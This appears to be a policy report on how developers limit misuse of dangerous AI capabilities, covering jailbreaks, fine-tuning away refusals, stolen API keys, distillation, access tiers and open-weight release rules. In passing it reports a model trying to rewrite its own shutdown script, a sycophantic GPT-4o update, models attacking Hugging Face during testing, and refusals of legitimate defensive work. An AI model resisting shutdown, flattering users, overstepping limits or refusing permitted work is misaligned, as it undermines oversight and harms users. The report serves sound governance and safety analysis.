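# Preventing Unauthorized Use of Dangerous AI Capabilities in Company-Served and Open-Weight Models

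## Served models, open weights and the ways a capability gets out

Some AI models can find exploitable flaws in software or help plan experiments on dangerous pathogens. Security teams and biologists want these abilities for ordinary work, but criminals and spies want them too. To supply legitimate users and stop malicious ones, a developer has to control who can use an ability and what they can do with it. How much control the developer has depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

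Weights are the numbers that training produces. A finished model is a very large file of weights, plus software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and change it. With a served model, the company keeps the file on its own or a cloud partner's computers, and outsiders send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). If the company posts the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists finer gradations. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a served model, meaning train it further on a small dataset of their own, without giving them the file. People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who publish weights don't release the training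 code and data.

The same model can be offered both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does with its models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company's December 2026 risk policy requires a separate approval for each, so DeepSeek could approve a model for hosting but not for download.

### A refusal hides an ability

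A chatbot's default behavior when asked for working attack code is usually to decline. Its capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get a result by rewording the request, adding tools or retraining it, which researchers call elicitation. Default behavior and capability can differ widely because a developer usually gets refusals by taking a model that already has the ability and training it to answer differently. The ability stays in the weights, which is why a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse, can work.

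Getting past a model's refusals sometimes takes no skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two open-weight models on a set of hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, mostly on tasks that involved reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

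Someone who holds a model's weights can permanently remove its safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by fine-tuning it for under $200 of computing. A tester who counts refusals therefore learns how a model behaves by default, but little about what it can do.

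### The same work, for good or harm

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a limited group of companies a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that Anthropic had used it to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An attacker who wanted to break into Firefox would begin with the same search. Whether the user then patches the vulnerabilities or exploits them is not visible to the model.

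Biology is harder still, because even the stated purpose may not show whether a request is safe to answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who had Claude draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project would identify viral genes that switch off part of the host's immune defense. Deleting such a gene weakens the virus in mice, so identifying it helps anyone trying to make the virus milder. The same knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to keep the gene, strengthen it or move it to another virus. Claude produced the draft in about an hour, and Anthropic's automated filters allowed it because the application focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm.

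*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who sent it and why, so a safety system that checks only the query will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones. Anthropic came to much the same view from its own cases, and concluded that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through a trusted access program, which limits them to vetted users.

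### Four routes to unauthorized use

The simplest route is account misuse, in which someone opens an account and uses it for harm. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow, aimed at network appliances, found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts. It does not sell Claude in China, so the operators probably should not have had accounts at all. Real cases often mix this route with the next.

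The next route is borrowed or stolen access, in which an unauthorized person uses a genuine account. In the same Anthropic report, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model) stolen from paying customers. The attacker rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Restricted models attract such attempts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and on documents, reported that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of the company's habits. The group apparently launched no attacks.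 A security executive quoted in that article thought a leak was nearly inevitable, since about 40 companies had the model and thousands of their employees could probably reach it.

The third route is copying, either of a model's weights or of its abilities. Theft of the weights would be the worst case, since the thief could strip the safeguards from a top model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed instance as of December 2025. Abilities can be copied without a break-in through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another until it acquires the other's skills. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company had attributed 151 million exchanges over three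 months to Alibaba alone. These are one competitor's accusations against others and rest largely on its own records, though Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated some of the earlier ones. Distillation does not copy the safeguards along with the skills, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges barely touch on those subjects.

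Finally, someone can download published weights, as the developer intended, and modify them without deceiving anyone. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 6,500 models labeled with terms that mean their safeguards are gone. The label does not show that a model can do anything dangerous, and many of these models may be too weak to matter. But this route already causes harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

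### What a developer can still do after release

How a model is released determines which of these routes the developer can still act against afterward. The right-hand column below covers copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that also hosts its open-weight model keeps all the controls in the left-hand column for the hosted version.

| Action | Served model | Open-weight model, after download |
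|---|---|---|
| Verify users | Can require identity, employer or purpose before granting access | Can check people only at the moment of download; they can pass the file on |
| Watch use | Can log and review requests, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Cannot; the model runs on the holder's machines |
| Limit rates | Can cap requests per account | Cannot; only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
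| Update safeguards | Can change them for everyone at once | Can publish a safer version that no one has to install |
| Revoke access | Can close an account or cancel a key | Cannot |
| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off for all users | Can stop offering the file; existing copies keep working |

"Can" in the left column means that the developer has the power, but a determined user may still get around it. After Anthropic banned a reseller that was routing virologists' requests around its regional blocks, the operator returned within days under new identities. Some of the traffic also ran through a service that keeps no record of what users send, which made monitoring less effective. Served models don't reliably resist jailbreaks either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal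 jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. When a safeguard fails on a served model, however, the company can try again to stop the misuse.

The difference between served and open-weight models is clearest when a company wants to withdraw one. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US government order (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If OpenAI and every hosting site deleted the file tomorrow, it would help somewhat, because casual users would have trouble finding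 the model, but anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who download them also get none of the safeguards that sit outside the weights. A company that serves a model usually runs separate programs on its servers to scan requests and answers. A person who downloads the weights gets the model without those programs, and can choose not to run any filter the developer includes in the download. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews. The test concerned a different danger from misuse, but it gives an idea of how much may depend on such filters.

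A developer's safety test covers only the particular file tested. Toh and Jain point out that versions others make from that file by retraining, merging or adding tools might fail the same test.

Even so, publishing weights is not a mistake in general, because many users want the same properties that prevent recall. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that a hospital or laboratory, for example, can run the model without sending data to anyone, and that no provider can alter or retire the base model.

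### Structured access

The case for serving a model instead of publishing it goes back to the early days of large language models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings to share or withhold. Toby Shevlane, at the University of Oxford, thought this question too narrow, because a model is a tool people can use as well as information they can copy. A developer can therefore let people use a model in certain ways without giving them a copy. OpenAI was already doing this with GPT-3, which approved users reached through an interface.

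He argued that withholding part of the information works badly for dual-use technology, because no partial release permits only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model as published, but those who found substitute code online could use it fully.

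Shevlane divided the developer's task into use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what, and with which abilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. He thought both could in principle apply to a model on the user's own computer, but called applying them there "an uphill struggle". He listed early attempts, such as weights that work only with a secret key.

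He also took up the obvious objection, that structured access concentrates power in the companies that grant it. His first answer was that governments could set the terms, as they do for selling alcohol to minors, which helps only where a government has done so. His second is more interesting. Publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it and gives nobody a say over how others do, and wide availability may well favor those who are already strong. (Cheap handcuffs, he remarks, mostly help the police.)

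### Three families of control

Current methods fall into three groups: those that control who gets access, those that block things during use, and those that limit what the model itself can do. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* uses a similar division into procedural, scaffolding-based and model-based measures.

Access controls include identity checks and access tiers, which give better-vetted users access to more capabilities. They work best against account misuse, because checking who the user is can supply context that a request lacks. A stolen key weakens them, because the system treats the thief as the rightful owner. Rate limits and bans make distillation slower and more expensive but don't prevent it. Access controls have no effect on someone who has the model's weights.

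Blocking during use relies mainly on safety classifiers, separate models that judge requests and answers. They work regardless of who is logged in, so they cover stolen access as well as ordinary accounts. Anthropic found that a researcher in an unsupported region had spent weeks using its models to plan work to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on its stronger models block that subject, and every exchange took place on two of its weakest models, where the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. Classifiers do less well where harmful and useful requests look alike. Blocking dangerous answers also will not fully stop a distiller, who can still copy general reasoning skill from the other answers. Classifiers, too, are useless once someone else has the weights.

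Only changes to the model itself travel with the weights. For instance, the developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Such a change can help on all four routes, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train the ability back in, and Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A developer can therefore hope only for tamper resistance, which means making the safeguards hard to undo.

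Removing a dangerous ability from a model also takes it away from legitimate users. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a company serving a model can avoid this by keeping two versions, one with the ability and one without, and giving only users who have passed a review access to the first. The company then has to guard that version's weights especially carefully, because anyone who stole them would get the ability without the controls around it.

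## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and whether to publish the weights

Every restriction also limits legitimate users, so a developer must determine which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify one. OpenAI serves its best models itself, while DeepSeek usually publishes the weights of its own, but both companies follow roughly the same steps. They identify a harm, set a capability threshold, measure the new model against it, and then choose how to release the model.

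"Cyber risk" is too vague to test for. A company needs to specify who might do what, and which step the model would make easier. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, lists the four areas that DeepSeek examines. For chemical and biological weapons, DeepSeek checks whether a model lowers the barrier at any stage, from designing and acquiring the agent to releasing and spreading it. For cyberattacks, it is concerned with large-scale attacks, so help with defacing a school's website would presumably not count. The other two areas are mass manipulation and loss of control, though loss of control has more to do with the model's own behavior than with misuse.

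A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer stops treating a model as ordinary. Developers do best to set it before they test, because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to raise it. An absolute threshold describes what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. A relative threshold compares the model with others that people can already use. OpenAI applied an absolute threshold to its model Astra, while DeepSeek sorts its models by relative ones. The choice matters a great deal when all developers' models are improving at once, because a relative threshold rises as the available models improve.

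### Astra: judging a served model

In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties the company's precautions to what a model can do. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level, as reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. The ability to work without direction is probably the most important part, because it gives attackers skills they never had, rather than only making experts faster.

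Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test that OpenAI built from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model. During the test, Astra also discovered two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and combined them in one attack. The zero-days are stronger evidence than the score because the threshold describes finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

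OpenAI decided to release Astra generally but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". The group includes the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access program, and its members are broadly responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without helping attackers too much.

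Because Astra runs on OpenAI's servers, the company could assess the model together with the safeguards around it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and in one evaluation it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters a lot if an attacker can keep asking. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again. Still, refusals alone would have been weak protection, and OpenAI added monitoring that can halt suspicious activity partway through.

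OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes flag innocent work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may then have to review the flagged action, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI also conceded that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

Measuring the ability was itself risky, because testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to see everything it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating other models with its production safeguards off when the models attacked the Hugging Face platform. Based on later tests, the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. It has since isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors its agents more closely.

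### gpt-oss: judging a model that anyone can retrain

If OpenAI had been considering publishing Astra's weights, the 91.5% figure would have been almost useless for that decision, because the monitoring would have stayed on OpenAI's servers and a competent person with the weights could have trained the refusals away. Before an open-weight release, the developer has to measure the most dangerous version of the model that a capable attacker could make from the weights.

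OpenAI tried to make that version itself before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, using a method it called malicious fine-tuning and described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with access to a web browser, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

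They then compared the retrained models with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI served at the time. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the capabilities people could already download. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

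OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the threshold under "Critical", in both subjects, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below "High", whatever other companies publish. The comparison with open-weight models, by contrast, shows only that gpt-oss added little to what was available in the summer of 2025.

The strength of either result as evidence depends on how hard OpenAI tried. Its researchers knew the model and had far more computing power than most criminals, so the experiment may well overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. It is weaker evidence about what a government with a large laboratory could achieve, and weaker still about what will be possible in the future. Although the weights of gpt-oss will not change, people will find better ways to fine-tune them and better tools to attach to them. A company that serves a model can repeat the assessment as these methods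 improve and tighten its controls if the result is worse, but a company that has already published the weights can't reverse that decision.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable tests. The comparison with a served model is less reassuring now, too. "Weaker than o3" was reassuring because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". OpenAI now serves Astra, which is above "Critical", so an open-weight model weaker than Astra could still be very dangerous. The method of the gpt-oss study still makes sense, but anyone repeating it would need a different standard of comparison.

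### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models estimates marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. This approach is sensible because if criminals can already download a model that does the same thing equally well, withholding another one deprives legitimate users without protecting anyone. Estimating marginal risk also helps testers avoid the common mistake of counting everything dangerous that a model can explain, including what a search engine would find in a minute.

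Each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer may publish a model up to 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, ten successive releases at that limit would make the best available model 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as useful as the original, without anyone having decided to allow a 63% increase. Özcan and colleagues make this objection to the gpt-oss decision, which they say rested on "a moving target" and on OpenAI's internal rules, with no outside oversight.

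A developer under such a rule can also get permission to publish without changing its model, by waiting until a competitor publishes a stronger one. Its own model then adds nothing to what is already available, so the least careful developer in the world sets the standard for the others.

An attacker cannot use a served model with working safeguards as freely as a downloaded one. A developer that counts the served model's full ability in its baseline will therefore underestimate what its own open release adds. One remedy is to keep an absolute ceiling alongside the comparison with the baseline, as OpenAI in effect did with o3. Another is to record the cumulative effect of successive releases as well as the effect of each.

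### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy combines a comparison with other models and a limit of its own. The company posted a 12-page summary on its website on December 3, titled (in translation) "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". The outlet Guancha noticed that the file was gone by the next day and worked from a copy that social media users had saved. Guancha reported no reason for the removal, so DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it.

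DeepSeek says it is committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as the risk. For each new model, it assesses what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a controlled interface. Zhao (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately in each risk area and disregards overall rankings. A model that is unremarkable overall could still be among the best at hacking.

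The result places the model in one of three tiers for that area. The table follows Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), and ChinaTechNews adds that the ethics committee must also approve an L3 release.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the served frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
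| L3 | Level with or above the served frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval; otherwise no publication |

DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model through its website, since hosting requires separate approval. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to iFeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

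A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek will not risk. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha, the framework defines them by where someone deploys the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables that person to do. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. In principle, this gives L2 and L3 models an absolute limit, which a pure comparison does not provide.

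In practice an outsider can't check it. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full margin analyses. Two honest experts might disagree about whether a margin is sufficient, and Cheng asks how anyone will quantify it. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from inside the company, including management, product and operations staff, though it can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, which should help if the company enforces it.

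The L1 tier shares the weakness of assessing models by marginal risk. A model weaker than the best downloadable one needs no red-line analysis, even if the downloadable one is dangerous. An L2 model can therefore become L1 without changing, once another company publishes the weights of a better one. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since its risk estimates are supposed to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The published accounts don't describe what happens when the cumulative figure grows too large.

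A second gap is that DeepSeek's tests may not account for fine-tuning by attackers. DeepSeek switches off the filters on its servers and tests the bare model, which is much closer to what a downloader gets than the hosted service is. But the bare model still has its refusal training, and the press accounts of the policy mention no malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Without that step, a tester might record a refusal where an attacker with a few hundred dollars would get an answer. DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to, as Liu reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). That distinction is useful for loss of control but of little use against someone who holds the weights, because they can change the model's inclinations.

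The comparison with the served frontier probably errs toward caution, at least for hacking. Only OpenAI's chosen testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities, so DeepSeek presumably has to compare its models with the restricted version. That would make the frontier look lower than it is and place more of DeepSeek's models in L3.

### How far open models trail served ones

DeepSeek's middle tier covers only the gap in capability between the best open-weight models and the best served ones. If that gap closed, any model that beat its open competitors would be classified as L3.

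Özcan and colleagues, writing not long after the gpt-oss release, put the performance gap at about 15% and thought it was shrinking. That figure is now old. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a company statement that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within "a few months" of the best American ones. This is a competitor's estimate and covers Chinese models in general, but it is a fair guide to open-weight models because leading Chinese developers publish the weights of so many of theirs. The gap in a particular subject, such as virology, could be wider or narrower.

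Open-weight models trail served ones by a few months, which limits what restricting a served model can achieve. OpenAI can keep Astra's strongest hacking abilities from the public, but if a downloadable model matches them next spring, the restriction will have given defenders only a few months to find and repair flaws first. That time is still valuable, and a developer can plan to use it by giving defenders early access. Served models also provide advance warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

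The gap may not close at the same rate in every area. Under its L3 rule, DeepSeek would withhold its own weights in the areas where it caught up. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open releases safer. If these companies follow through, open models may trail further behind in hacking than in ordinary programming, though it is uncertain how far anyone can separate the two.

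### The dispute over publishing

Kimi K3 also set off a public argument. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models. Anthropic did not sign the letter and replied with Amodei's statement.

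The letter begins with the history of open-source software. In the 1980s many people believed that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code, and the open-source pioneers proved them wrong. Their work now supports most of the internet and much of the US military's computing. The signatories expect openness to do the same for AI. The comparison holds well for cost and shared knowledge, but less well for safety. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, which nobody can yet do reliably with weights. When volunteers fix a flaw in open software, most users want the fix, whereas someone misusing a model wants the unfixed version.

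Researchers have a stronger claim to the weights than the analogy suggests. With the weights, they can examine a model's internals, retrain it and try to break it without asking a company's permission. Much of what outsiders know about how easily safeguards can be removed comes from studying open-weight models.

Privacy matters to people who handle confidential material. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defends open models for analyzing sensitive data, regulated work and authorized security testing. A company that serves a model could promise confidentiality by contract, but some users may not be allowed to rely on that promise.

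Open weights also free users from depending on a few suppliers. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack on the company, the models refused, apparently because defending against a hack looked too much like hacking. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead, as Forlini recounts. Vetted access could have solved the same problem, but only if someone had arranged it before the attack. Suppliers can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, leaving customers without a copy.

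The argument about power is harder to settle. Webster (2026) describes cheaper, customizable models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can host themselves and that compete directly with the served models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without them, a handful of companies would decide what AI costs and who may use it. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, think stricter scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, in which the largest companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic stands to gain from such rules. The signatories also have a financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

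However, publication cannot be undone, while a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it a year later, after its users have gone a year without it. This is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is very large and the tests are uncertain. The reason weakens as comparable models spread, because a developer that waits while three others publish prevents very little harm. Delay can also have lasting effects, since companies that gain a dominant position while open models are held back might keep it.

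Amodei accepts part of the case for openness. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good", agrees that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He argues that a ban on use by American businesses would do little against misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries less about Chinese open-weight models than about a model trained in secret for the Chinese military, which would never be released publicly. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, by contrast counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models and treats them as a growing threat to US national security.

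He disagrees with two of the letter's claims, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. But vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well, as it largely did during the American Covid-19 vaccine program.

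The balance may differ between subjects. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a good model to search a program for flaws before attackers do, and the program's maker can send a fix to every user within days, though many will be slow to install it. No comparable defense exists against a new biological virus. If so, a developer could reasonably publish a model that is strong at finding software flaws but not one equally strong at designing pathogens, and a rating for each risk area, like DeepSeek's, makes more sense than a single verdict on open weights.

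Amodei would base the decision on mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks. The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or served, but exempt weaker models from startups and universities. He believes this is close to a consensus, and Mishcon de Reya also wants rules to depend on capability and risk rather than openness alone. Agreement on testing does not settle who sets the threshold or what evidence is enough to pass. Özcan and colleagues object that each developer now decides both for itself, and propose shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Amodei adds that the tests would work only if they were global and included China. He thinks this may be possible at least for biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

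## Verifying who may use a restricted capability

A request to find vulnerabilities often doesn't show what the user plans to do with them, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore vet people who do security work and relax the safeguards on their served models for those who pass.

### From application to withdrawal

An applicant first describes who they are and what work they do. In an organization, an administrator applies once for everyone. The developer then checks that the applicant is real. According to its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driver's license or similar document, and sometimes a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number.

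Checking a person's identity makes it easier to ban them later, but a criminal can pass an identity check. The developer therefore also reviews the person's work, looking for evidence it can verify independently, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for reporting a flaw.

If the developer approves the application, it assigns a tier that determines the tasks for which it relaxes the safeguards. In most organizations, an administrator must then turn on access for particular people or projects. OpenAI leaves this access off by default, so an approved engineer's everyday requests still go through the ordinary safeguards.

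Approval also brings security duties, because an attacker who can't pass the review may try to take over the account of someone who did. The developer monitors how members use the model, and Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data for this purpose. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

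OpenAI started a pilot in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and offered more permissive models by invitation only. In April it announced it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported. Those who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused less often. By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attacks.

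In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorized offensive work, such as developing exploits or testing an organization's defenses by attacking them.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), shows why Red needed a separate model. OpenAI measured how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its best general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still made it refuse almost all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed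 95.0%.

That figure measures willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test under its standard settings. Sol also scored higher at finding and writing up vulnerabilities. A user with Blue access therefore has a very capable model that still declines the most dangerous tasks.

The access each tier grants now also depends on the model. By late November, the Blue tier relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users generally needed Red for the same relaxed safeguards on Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from network addresses the customer has registered.

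Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program. They also need a hardware security key, a physical device that proves at login that its owner is present. The secret inside can't be copied, so a thief with only the password can't get in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI first set a September 1 deadline for these keys, then gave existing users until October 1. Someone who turns off the required security settings can lose access, and has to verify their identity again and reapply.

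OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion concerns how useful the applicant is, so an honest applicant with a minor project could presumably be turned down. The company says a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

### Anthropic's path from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group in Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported the release on April 7 in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The project was supposed to give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before similar models reached the public or malicious actors.

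The first group reportedly had 40 to 50 organizations, including Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 more in 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. By then the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become the people who must confirm, report and fix them. A head start therefore helps defenders less than its length suggests, because they remain exposed to a known flaw until they patch it.

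Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, a free program that relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. In October it expanded the program to three tiers and added the Mythos models. It is moving Glasswing members to the top tier, and they need no new approval for current models.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
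|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, offensive tools, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

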